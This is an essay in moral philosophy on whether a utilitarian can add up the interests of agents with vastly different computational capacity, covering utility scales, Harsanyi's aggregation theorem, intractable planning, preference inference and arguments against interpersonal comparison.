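# Comparing the interests of agents with very different computational capacity in a utilitarian sum

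## What must a utilitarian know before adding up the interests of different agents?

According to utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone it affects. For each option, a utilitarian adds up the gains to each individual and subtracts the losses, then picks the option with the highest total. This assumes that one individual's gain and another's loss can be compared on the same scale.

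People make such comparisons all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist John Harsanyi (2008), gives the example of someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. But the friends are all human, with similar nervous systems and lives. It is much less obvious that a common scale exists for two agents when one can compute vastly more than the other, or what would determine its unit if it does.

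### Interests and computational capacity

An agent's interests are whatever makes its life or situation go better or worse for it. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their accounts into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that an agent's life goes well to the extent that the agent's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that well-being includes things other than pleasant experience or satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship.

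When agents differ greatly in kind, the choice among these accounts can determine which of them are included in the sum at all. An agent that has great computational capacity but feels nothing has no interests if hedonism is true, though a desire theorist may credit it with some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account covers every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. Other philosophers propose one theory for humans and another for non-humans. A utilitarian who agreed with them might have to add one agent's pleasures to another's achievements, and would need an exchange rate for that too.

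Computational capacity has three parts: how fast an agent processes information, how many distinct states it can represent, and how hard a problem it can solve. Speed and the number of states have physical measures that apply to any device. According to the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a device's energy limits its speed, and its degrees of freedom (the independent ways its physical state can vary) limit how much information it can process. His *Computational capacity of the universe* measures capacity in elementary operations and bits. Problem-solving power depends on method as well as hardware, because a slow machine with a good algorithm can finish a task that a fast machine with a poor one never would.

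Computational capacity can be measured in the same units for any agent, but those units don't measure the agent's interests. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any dog, but hardly anyone concludes that the calculator has more at stake.

### Where utility numbers come from

The standard way to assign numbers to an agent's preferences uses its preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. A coconut gets utility 0 and a banana gets utility 1. The utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which the person finds a strawberry for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. For example, a strawberry might have utility 0.7 and an apple, measured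 the same way, 0.3.

The same numbers can be used to work out the utility of gambles over the other fruit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets a strawberry or an apple. If we replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut gamble that the person finds equally good, the overall chance of a banana is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 0.5, which is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the expected utility, and a list of numbers that behaves this way is a utility function.

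The construction works only for an agent with orderly preferences. The agent must be able to rank any two prospects, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two gambles must not change which gamble it prefers. No outcome may be so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first theorem of this kind in 1944.

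Only convenience made the coconut 0 and the banana 1. Put them at 20 and 120 instead, and the apple moves to 50 and the strawberry to 90, with every preference between fruits and between gambles intact. In general, if *u* is a utility function for an agent, so is

*u*′ = α*u* + β, for any positive number α and any number β.

The number β shifts the zero and α changes the unit. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences. The difference between apple and strawberry is a third larger than the difference between coconut and apple on both the old scale (0.4 against 0.3) and the new one (40 against 30).

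We can test such differences in behaviour. Harsanyi points out that the step from A to A′ is larger for an agent than the step from B to B′ exactly when the agent prefers an even gamble between A′ and B to an even gamble between B′ and A. But the same agent has to rank both gambles. We can therefore use Ann's choices to compare her steps with one another, and Bob's choices to compare his, but we can't use either's choices to compare Ann's steps with Bob's.

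### Why the unit matters

The gap is fatal to a naive sum. Suppose Ann does best under option X and Bob under option Y, with these utilities:

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob, in units one tenth the size | 0 | 6 |
| New total | 1 | 6 |

X has the higher total on the first count and Y on the second, even though Bob's preferences are the same and he would accept and refuse the same gambles as before. The only change is that his preferences are written in a smaller unit. Moving his zero doesn't change which option wins. Adding 5 to both of Bob's original numbers raises both totals by 5, so X is still ahead by 0.4.

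A utilitarian needs unit comparisons between agents but not level comparisons. A unit comparison is a judgement that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Greaves and Lederman treat the degree to which a child with an extra scoop of ice cream is better off than a child without one as a matter of units. A level comparison is a judgement that one agent is better or worse off than another. Utilitarians can do without these because, as Harsanyi explains, the ranking of options does not depend on whether different people's utilities start from comparable zero points. A theory that gives priority to the worst-off individual needs level comparisons, to identify that person, but not unit comparisons.

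Nebel notes that knowing differences in well-being is enough only when the same individuals exist under every option. To tell whether adding an individual would raise the total, a utilitarian must also know whether that individual's well-being is above or below zero, which requires a zero point that is not arbitrary.

Level comparisons can also supply unit comparisons indirectly. Harsanyi shows that if two agents each have a utility function of the kind described above, matching them at two levels is enough to match their units. Suppose Ann at her worst is exactly as well off as Bob 40% of the way up his scale, and Ann at her best is as well off as Bob at 50%. Then the distance between Ann's worst and best outcomes equals a tenth of the distance between Bob's. This method requires someone to establish the two matches.

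### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Why add utilities at all, instead of multiplying them or looking only at the smallest? Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied what is still the best-known argument. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, it has three premises. Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the conditions for a utility function. So does the moral ranking, the one that orders prospects as better or worse overall. And if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. From these it follows that the moral value *W* of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In the notation of Mongin (1994), with *W* for his social utility,

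*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where each *a* is the weight on one individual's utility and *b* is a constant that drops out of every comparison.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's short derivation of the result for two people shows where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the outcome in which both get bananas have moral value 1, and the outcome in which both get coconuts have moral value 0. Let *w* be the moral value of Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* the moral value of the reverse. If an apple has utility *a* for Ann, giving her an apple and Bob a coconut has moral value *aw*, because Bob is indifferent and the moral ranking must follow Ann's. If a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob, giving him a strawberry and Ann a coconut has moral value *sv*.

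Now compare two coin tosses. One gives either an apple to Ann and a strawberry to Bob, or coconuts to both. The other gives either an apple to Ann and a coconut to Bob, or a coconut to Ann and a strawberry to Bob. Each person faces the same even chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good for each and therefore equally good overall. Write *x* for the moral value of an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Bob. Then half of *x* equals half of (*aw* + *sv*), and

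*x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The theorem establishes a weighted sum but does not determine the weights *w* and *v*. Setting *a* and *s* to 1 shows that the weights must add up to 1, but they can otherwise be any positive numbers. A moralist who thinks Ann's whole scale matters as much as Bob's has *w* = 0.5, and one who thinks Bob's matters 99 times as much has *w* = 0.01. Both satisfy every premise. The theorem derives the weights from a given moral ranking, so a person who lacks the weights cannot use it to choose a ranking.

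One can remove the weights from the formula by choosing units for Ann and Bob that absorb them, but this changes only the notation. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most weighted utilitarianism, since utilities derived from separate individual rankings contain no standard for comparing people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that an equal-treatment principle puts everyone on one scale. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it, however, one must already know when two individuals are at the same level.

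Harsanyi thought that a moral agent who satisfies his premises has to act as if making comparisons between people, much as a consistent gambler acts as if assigning probabilities. Philosophers still argue over whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons, implies them, or does without them. Nebel sides with Harsanyi in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* and holds that it does without them. All three readings have much the same practical consequence for someone who has to choose between X and Y. Consistency commits that person to some weights, but the evidence for any particular weights has to come from elsewhere.

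Calling the result utilitarian also assumes that utility is proportional to well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utility function built from gambles need not meet this condition. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. A utilitarian should call the two outcomes equal, since total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer precisely to any one quantity, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to define it precisely. If she is right, that resolves the worry about each individual's scale taken alone, but the exchange rate between scales remains open.

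### Two agents and one number

Suppose a small agent with little computational capacity can distinguish 10 steps between its worst and best outcomes, and a large agent with a great deal of capacity can distinguish 1,000,000. Suppose also that each agent's steps are equal in welfare for that agent, which sets Sen's worry aside. An agent's range is the distance from its worst outcome to its best.

Option A moves the small agent from its worst outcome to its best and moves the large agent down by 1% of its range, which is 10,000 of its steps. Option B changes nothing.

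Let *k*, the range ratio, be the number of times more the large agent's whole range is worth than the small agent's. With the small agent's range as the unit, A brings a gain of 1 and a loss of one hundredth of *k*, so its value is

1 − *k*/100,

and the value of B is 0. Option A is better exactly when *k* is below 100. At *k* = 10 it is worth 0.9 of the small agent's range. At *k* = 1,000 it does net harm equal to nine such ranges. In terms of Harsanyi's theorem, with both agents' utilities running from 0 to 1, *k* is the large agent's weight divided by the small agent's.

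The formula does not include the step counts. The difference between a million steps and ten would matter only if there were a reason to think that a step is worth the same to both agents, or that finer discrimination makes for a wider range. Giving both agents a scale from 0 to 1, known as range normalisation, does not avoid the question, because adding up the results sets *k* to 1. Every proposal for comparing the two agents is in effect a proposal about *k*, and a utilitarian choosing between A and B has to know at least whether *k* is above or below 100.

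Lionel Robbins influentially opposed comparisons between people in the 1930s, and on a view like his *k* has no value, so there is nothing to know. Harsanyi thought such critics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life. He was less sure about people who admire very esoteric abstract art, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether their enjoyment is great and genuine or whether they are deceiving themselves. The small agent and the large one may well differ more than the admirer and the outsider do. But Harsanyi also held that a comparison can be badly mistaken without being meaningless. On that view, *k* could have a definite value that neither agent can find.

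## If one agent cannot compute another's interests, are those interests incomparable?

A small agent cannot follow most of what a large agent plans, but this does not by itself make their interests incomparable. There are three reasons an agent might be unable to determine the range ratio *k*. The ratio might have no value, in which case the interests are incomparable. It might have a value that nobody has the evidence to discover, which makes it unknowable. Or the evidence might exist, but computing the value from it would take an infeasible amount of computation, which makes it intractable.

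Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, though counting them at the time would have been easy. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no computer could search through all the possible games. Hardly anyone concludes that either question has no answer.

A problem can be intractable only if it has a correct answer, because computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to find their correct answers. Intractability could produce incomparability only if an agent's interests consisted partly in the results of its own computations. A computation that the agent could never finish might then leave a gap in the facts about what is good for it.

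### Plans that the small agent cannot follow

Much of what matters to a very capable agent may depend on what it can go on to do. Losing a spare part harms it only because of the plans that the loss rules out. To measure the harm exactly, someone would have to find the agent's best plans with and without the part, and this gets hard very quickly when the planner can't see the whole situation.

For example, a doctor might give a patient one of two drugs each day and see only whether the patient is better or worse the next morning, never the disease itself. A complete plan specifies a drug for the first day, one for each of the two possible results by the second day, one for each of the four possible sequences of results by the third, and so on. Over *T* days, the plan contains 2^*T* − 1 choices between the two drugs.

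| Days | Decisions in a complete plan | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

If agents had to check plans one at a time, extra capacity would help them very little. An agent that can check 32,768 plans can handle four days. With 100,000 times the capacity, it could check about 3.3 billion plans, which is enough for five days but far too few for six.

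The count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because there may be a way to avoid checking every plan. A doctor who could see the disease could start from the last day, find the best drug for each state the disease might be in, then do the same for the day before, and so on back to the start. Researchers already had efficient methods like this one for problems with fully visible states. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that problems with partly hidden states are PSPACE-complete, which means they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. An agent facing such a problem most likely cannot even compute the best actions efficiently as it goes along, however much it prepares beforehand. This conclusion depends on conjectures that nearly all computer scientists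 believe but nobody has proved.

Settling for a near-best plan helps less than one might hope. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that efficient methods are unlikely to guarantee a plan within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best one. Even calculating how well a given compact plan can be expected to do is hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that calculation in a class of problems between NP, which includes many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and PSPACE. These results concern worst cases, and a particular agent may face an easy one.

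At least one of the doctor's plans is still best, because there are finitely many of them and each has a definite expected result.

### How little of the computation the sum needs

Someone adding up interests can leave the planning to the large agent and learn how much an option affects it without knowing its plans. As with the bananas and coconuts, two anchor outcomes fix the agent's scale, and one probability places any other outcome between them. Let the agent's worst outcome be 0 and its best be 1. Suppose it finds its present situation exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, and that under option A the 80% drops to 79%. Then A would make the agent worse off by 1% of its range.

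Yes-or-no questions are enough to find such a probability if the agent answers honestly. The first question is whether the agent prefers the outcome to an even gamble between the anchors, and each later question moves the odds up or down according to the previous answer. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so twenty answers narrow it to about one part in a million.

If the anchors must be the agent's true extremes, someone has to find its best possible outcome, which may itself be a hard planning problem. But any two outcomes can serve as anchors if one is better for the agent than the other and the person computing the sum can judge how much the difference between them should count. That judgement is the comparison between agents, and it can't be derived from the large agent's preferences among gambles, however many questions we ask about them.

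The large agent may also be unable to work out the probability, because its future may depend on plans too long for it to evaluate. Suppose it can establish only that its loss from A would be between 0.5% and 1.5% of its range. A is then better than B if *k* is below about 67, and worse if *k* is above 200. For values in between, either option could have the higher total, and the aggregator needs a rule for choosing with a rough scale. Someone confident that *k* is around 10 can choose A without a more exact figure.

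Whether an exact figure exists inside that interval depends on what interests are. For a hedonist, A will lead to some amount of pleasure and pain whether or not anyone can calculate it in advance. Many desire theorists can give a similar answer. According to *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference is satisfied if and only if the thing preferred is the case, whether or not the subject knows about it or feels anything. So if the large agent has definite preferences between final outcomes, the value of A follows from those preferences and the probabilities, just as the value of a chess position follows from the rules.

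For a desire theorist who counts only the preferences an agent can actually form, however, an infeasible computation can leave a gap in the facts. Suppose the large agent has never settled how A compares with the gamble, and its answer would depend on which considerations it happened to reach first. On this view, there is then no indifference probability. This conclusion needs the extra premise that an interest must be a preference the agent is able to form. The theorist could instead count what the agent would prefer after unlimited reflection, which gives an answer if such reflection would always end in the same place.

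### Predicting an agent without knowing what it wants

The large agent has a different problem. It may be able to predict everything the small agent does and still not know what is good for the small agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from an observer in this position. The observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching. They were writing about AI systems that infer what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent that might make mistakes.

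They split the agent into a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. All of the agent's skill and biases belong to the planner. A pair fits the agent if *p*(*R*) is the observed behaviour. Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

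Suppose the small agent crawls toward light whenever it can. All of these descriptions fit:

- It wants light and is good at getting it.
- It wants darkness and picks the worst available action every time.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and always succeeds.

Option A now floods the small agent's surroundings with light. We can't tell from perfect prediction alone even whether the small agent gains or loses, because that depends on what it wants. If it wants light, A takes it from its worst outcome to its best, and the total is 1 − *k*/100 as before. If it wants darkness, A takes it from its best outcome to its worst, and the total is −1 − *k*/100, which is negative for any positive *k*. If it wants nothing, only the large agent's loss counts.

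Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any program for a fitting pair also gives us the policy, since we only have to run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into a fixed routine with no goals, or into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. These degenerate pairs are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also adds little complexity, and it reverses the agent's goals without changing its behaviour. Penalising programs for long running times doesn't get rid of the degenerate pairs either.

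They also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are numerous and oddly specific, that cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule despite a very long search. This inference is weak, because a complicated description can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The laws of physics, for example, may be long and still be the shortest account of what happens. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable description would be the simplest after all, but only by the few symbols needed to add the minus signs, and a different choice of programming language could eliminate that margin.

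*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts preferences with theories in physics. If two physical theories agree on every prediction, it hardly matters which one we use. But two sets of preferences can make the same predictions, and someone who acts on the wrong set may still do the agent nothing but harm.

Later researchers have mostly studied how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals by assuming more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that no model of how goals lead to behaviour will be completely accurate, and ask how much inaccuracy the inference can tolerate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors about the goals, and a less wrong one led to smaller errors.

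*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If an observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which action is best but not how strongly the agent prefers it. To bound the error in the strength of preference, the paper assumes that the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(*λR*), where *R* is the agent's current estimate of the reward, which approaches the true reward over time, and *λ* measures how reliably the agent picks the better action.

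This makes it hard to compare agents, because an observer can infer only the product of *λ* and *R* from behaviour. Suppose one agent picks the better of two options 90% of the time and another does so 99% of the time. The product of *λ* and the difference in reward is about 2.2 for the first agent and 4.6 for the second. An observer who assumed the same *λ* for both would conclude that the second agent cares roughly twice as much about the choice. But the second agent may just make fewer mistakes, as one would expect if it has more computational capacity.

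Even an observer who can predict an agent's behaviour may not know what would benefit it. A dog that walks to its basket may like being in the basket, or it may like walking there. Carrying it there benefits it only in the first case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of this ambiguity, in which an observer can add a bonus to each action for the state it leads to, subtract that bonus from the rewards in that state, and predict the same behaviour. Watching the agent in two environments that work differently enough can remove the ambiguity, up to a constant. However, the observer needs the right model of how the agent chooses, which Armstrong and Mindermann say it can't infer from behaviour.

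A large agent might learn about a small agent's interests from its internal workings. Their appendix imagines Alice, who calls a bet by Bob at poker. If she wants to win, she might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing, her program might estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it is below a half. Both programs produce the same action in this hand, but an inspector could tell them apart if they knew what the variables stood for. A large agent could perhaps inspect or simulate a small one in this way. On their argument, it would still need assumptions linking the small agent's workings to what it wants, because no amount of observation implies those assumptions.

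### Agents with no single utility function

The discussion so far has assumed that the small agent has a definite set of preferences, even if nobody could identify it. Simple agents may not have one. For example, an agent might use three sensors to compare two seeds and take whichever seed scores higher on at least two of them.

| | Size | Nearness | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
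| Seed B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Seed C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The small agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The large agent can understand the small agent's sensors completely and compute its every choice in an instant, so the problem isn't caused by missing evidence or hard computation. The large agent could decide that one of the three choices is a mistake, but it would have to add an assumption about which one.

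Preferences can also have gaps. Suppose an agent always prefers more food to less and more warmth to less, but has no preference between being fed in the cold and being hungry in the warm. If it were indifferent, adding a crumb to the first option would make it prefer that option, but it still has no preference. Many utility functions fit such an agent. Suppose food could account for anything from 30% to 70% of its utility range, and an option takes it from no food to plenty while lowering the large agent's utility by 1% of that agent's range. The gain then equals the loss at a *k* between 30 and 70, depending on which utility function we use. If *k* is 50, there may be no fact about whether the option is better than doing nothing, even though we know *k* exactly.

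Other agents have preferences that are orderly at each moment but change over time. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of the model, an agent divides the size of a reward by one plus the delay in days. It prefers 10 units tomorrow (worth 5) to 15 units in three days (worth 3.75). Ten days earlier, the same rewards would have been worth about 0.83 and 1.07, so it would have preferred to wait for the larger one. A utilitarian has to decide whether the earlier or the later ranking counts. Inferring the goals behind such choices is no easier than usual. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), those goals can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

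### Reading preferences off a physical system

Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) proposes a definition that covers all such agents at once. It uses cellular automata, which are simple model worlds made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world is labelled as an agent. The world contains only structures, which are patterns of values on some set of cells, and the task is to identify each structure's preferences.

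His answer uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For a structure *str* and a possible utility function *u*,

P(*u* | *str*) = P(*str* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*str*).

P(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal *u* before we look at the structure, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(*str* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. If many structures would serve *u* equally well, each has a low probability. This is why a rock doesn't count as wanting to increase entropy, which tends to increase with or without the rock. A structure's welfare is then the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by P(*u* | *str*), and the utilitarian total is the sum of this welfare over every structure at every time.

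Suppose we consider only two goals for the light-seeking agent, light and darkness, and find them equally plausible in advance. Suppose also that a designer who wanted light would choose this agent with probability 0.08, and one who wanted darkness with probability 0.02. The goals then get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and flooding the place with light is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the agent. Option A is better if *k* is below 60, whereas the threshold would be 100 if we were certain that the agent wanted light.

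On Oesterheld's view, a physical structure has no "true intentions" beyond the structure itself, so the weighted average is all the welfare there is, and the weights don't represent uncertainty about a hidden truth. His definition of welfare includes the presumption that the designer was roughly rational. This presumption favours light over darkness, and Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide assumptions of this kind. Oesterheld concedes that the prior probabilities are ultimately subjective, and he leaves open which unit each utility function should have.

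Calculating the total would take an enormous amount of computation, because a world of only 100 cells contains about 10^30 structures at each moment and the definition also covers all possible utility functions. With the simplicity measure that Oesterheld suggests, the total is incomputable, which means that no program could calculate it even with unlimited time. The formula can still have a definite value once someone has fixed the probabilities. It may not have one in worlds with an infinite future, because an infinite sum can diverge or depend on the order in which we add its terms. Oesterheld allows that two histories may then be incomparable, but the reason would be the behaviour of the sum, not the difficulty of computing it. He admits that this difficulty makes the theory hard to judge, since nobody can check whether huge numbers of trivial structures would dominate the total.

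### Rightness without a usable procedure

*Act-utilitarianism* (Bales 1971) gives the standard utilitarian reply to the complaint that nobody can calculate the total, which is that the complaint confuses what makes an action right with how to decide what to do. On this view, option A is right if *k* is below 100, whether or not anyone can find that out. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) describes the indirect utilitarianism that builds on this distinction, in which people follow a manageable procedure while the total remains the standard of rightness.

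Bales's reply answers the objections from intractability and missing evidence, but not the one from incomparability, because a standard of rightness that refers to *k* requires *k* to have a value. The reply also doesn't give the seed-chooser a utility function.

It also leaves the choice of procedure unexplained. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker thinks that consequentialists should recommend deciding mostly by rules, but warns that this can be problematic if they deny that rules help determine which actions are right. Comparing unlike agents adds another difficulty. One rule might count every agent's range equally, and another might weight each range by computational capacity. With a capacity ratio of 100,000, the first favours A and the second favours B. To find out which rule does more good, a utilitarian would have to add up the results of following each, which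 requires at least a rough value for *k*.

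## What is the case that no common scale exists?

Some philosophers and economists think nothing could supply even a rough value for *k*. Their reasons depend on what they think interests are, but one argument, about evidence, applies on almost any account of interests.

### No test to settle the matter

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution. Its premise was that the more income a person has, the less that person values a bit more of it. Many economists inferred that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise about how one person values income but denied that it supports any comparison between two people.

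If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A both goods and see which one A chooses. But suppose they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000. A and B may each claim to be more satisfied. Neither can observe the other's satisfaction, and a blood test would not measure it.

Robbins granted that people make such comparisons every day, but thought they relied on convention. Western democracies, for example, assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If someone insisted that his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower one, we could call the claim hateful, but we couldn't refute it or prove our own assumption. Likewise, we couldn't prove or refute a large agent's claim that *k* is 1,000 or a small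 agent's claim that it is 1.

On Robbins's account, no observer at any time could have measured *k*, unlike the number of Caesar's hairs. Concluding that *k* has no value requires the further premise that a claim nobody could test is neither true nor false. Robbins mainly wanted to keep such comparisons out of economic science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist very slender. A Mises Wire article that favours a ban on such comparisons in welfare economics concedes that Robbins didn't dismiss them as meaningless.

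His argument would also rule out believing that other people feel pain, which most people won't accept. Neither a blood test nor anything else A can observe establishes that B feels pain at all, let alone how much. People who believe that others feel pain infer it as the best explanation of what they observe. The same kind of inference supports rough comparisons, since two people with similar nervous systems and similar burns probably suffer to a similar degree. But the inference depends on similarity, so it helps least in comparing a small agent with a large one, which may have neither structure nor history in common.

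### Interests that differ in kind

Even if we knew everything about how both agents work and what they want, each of the main accounts of well-being would still leave room for doubt about whether *k* has a value.

Desire theorists have trouble comparing agents because satisfying a preference isn't a feeling that comes in amounts, and a utility number records only where the preferred thing falls on the agent's own scale. Daniel Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) argues that the only way left to compare two agents' satisfaction is by how far up its own range each of them is, which amounts to setting *k* at 1. Hausman didn't find the results believable as comparisons of well-being, and he took this as a reason to reject the view that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. A desire theorist could reply that desires also differ in strength, perhaps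 in how firmly they hold an agent's attention. But then two agents with exactly the same preferences could differ in well-being, so the theory would no longer be about preferences alone.

Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) starts from the idea that whatever is good is good for some creature. What is good for a creature depends on its form of life. One elephant may live better than another by the standard for elephants, but no standard covers both elephants and ants, so we may be unable to say that an elephant's life is going better or worse than an ant's. In the running example, we could likewise say that option A gives the small agent everything its kind of life can offer and deprives the large agent of a hundredth of what its own kind can offer, without being able to say which matters more.

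On a strict version of this view, even easy cases have no answer. If the large agent stood to lose a billionth of its range instead of 1%, the two agents' standards would be just as separate. Yet most people would judge that the small agent then had more at stake, and anyone who agrees has accepted at least a rough comparison between forms of life.

Hedonists may lack a common scale too, although they seem better placed to find one because pleasure and pain presumably come in amounts. Whatever plays the role of pain in a silicon system might be a different type of state from pain in an animal, with a different origin, structure and function. If so, we could compare intensities among animals, and perhaps among silicon systems, but not between the two groups.

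Experiences that differ in type can still be comparable. Grief is different from toothache, yet a person who has had both can say which was worse, because both are unpleasant. In experiments, people can even match the loudness of a sound to the brightness of a light. But in these cases one mind has both experiences. To rule out comparison between minds, a sceptic needs the stronger claim that unpleasantness itself differs in type between them. Nobody has good evidence on this for silicon systems, since nobody knows whether they feel anything.

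### Adding a ranking to a measurement

The small agent might be able to rank outcomes but not gambles. There may then be no fact about whether the difference in value between two outcomes is larger for it than the difference between two others, and any numbers that preserve its ranking would describe it equally well. The large agent may have a utility function in which the sizes of these differences are meaningful. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem about combining interests measured on such different types of scale, and Hedden and Nebel (2024) give a short proof of one version in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. They apply it to concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy, and find it plausible that everyone's welfare has the same type of scale. But Khmelnitskaya was writing about groups of individuals, and an agent that can only rank outcomes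 would be an exception to the claim that everyone's welfare has the same type of scale.

The theorem is about rules that take each agent's utility numbers and rank all the options from best to worst overall. It requires a rule to meet these conditions:

- It works for any utility numbers the agents might have.
- It compares two options using only the agents' numbers for those options.
- It prefers any option that is better for everyone.
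- If it ranks one option above another, it still does so after a small enough change in the numbers.
- Its ranking stays the same when we rewrite either agent's numbers on another scale that describes that agent equally well.

Khmelnitskaya showed that under any such rule, the outcome depends only on the interests of one agent, or of one group of agents whose scales are comparable with each other.

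The reason is easiest to see with two agents. Here (1, −1) means an option that raises the small agent's utility by 1 and lowers the large agent's by 1, and (0, 0) means doing nothing. Multiplying the small agent's numbers by any positive *p* and the large agent's by any positive *q* only changes their units, so (*p*, −*q*) must compare with (0, 0) in the same way as (1, −1) does. If (1, −1) is better than doing nothing, then any gain to the small agent justifies any loss to the large one. If it is worse, no gain to the small agent can justify any loss to the large one. The options can't all be as good as doing nothing, because (2, −½) is better than (1, −1) for both agents.

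Suppose the small agent wins these conflicts, so (*p*, −*q*) is always better than (0, 0). Shifting each agent's zero then makes (0, 0) better than (−*p*, *q*), so the small agent's losses also outweigh the large agent's gains, however small *p* is. Now take (0, 1), which helps the large agent and leaves the small one as it was. If this were better than doing nothing, it would still be better after a tiny loss to the small agent, but any option with such a loss is worse than doing nothing. So helping the large agent doesn't make an option better even when the small agent is unaffected. The rule amounts to setting *k* to zero, and if the large agent had won the conflicts, it would have amounted to setting *k* to infinity.

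This argument assumes only that we may rewrite the two agents' scales independently. It therefore applies equally whether the small agent's interests are only ranked or both agents have a proper utility function.

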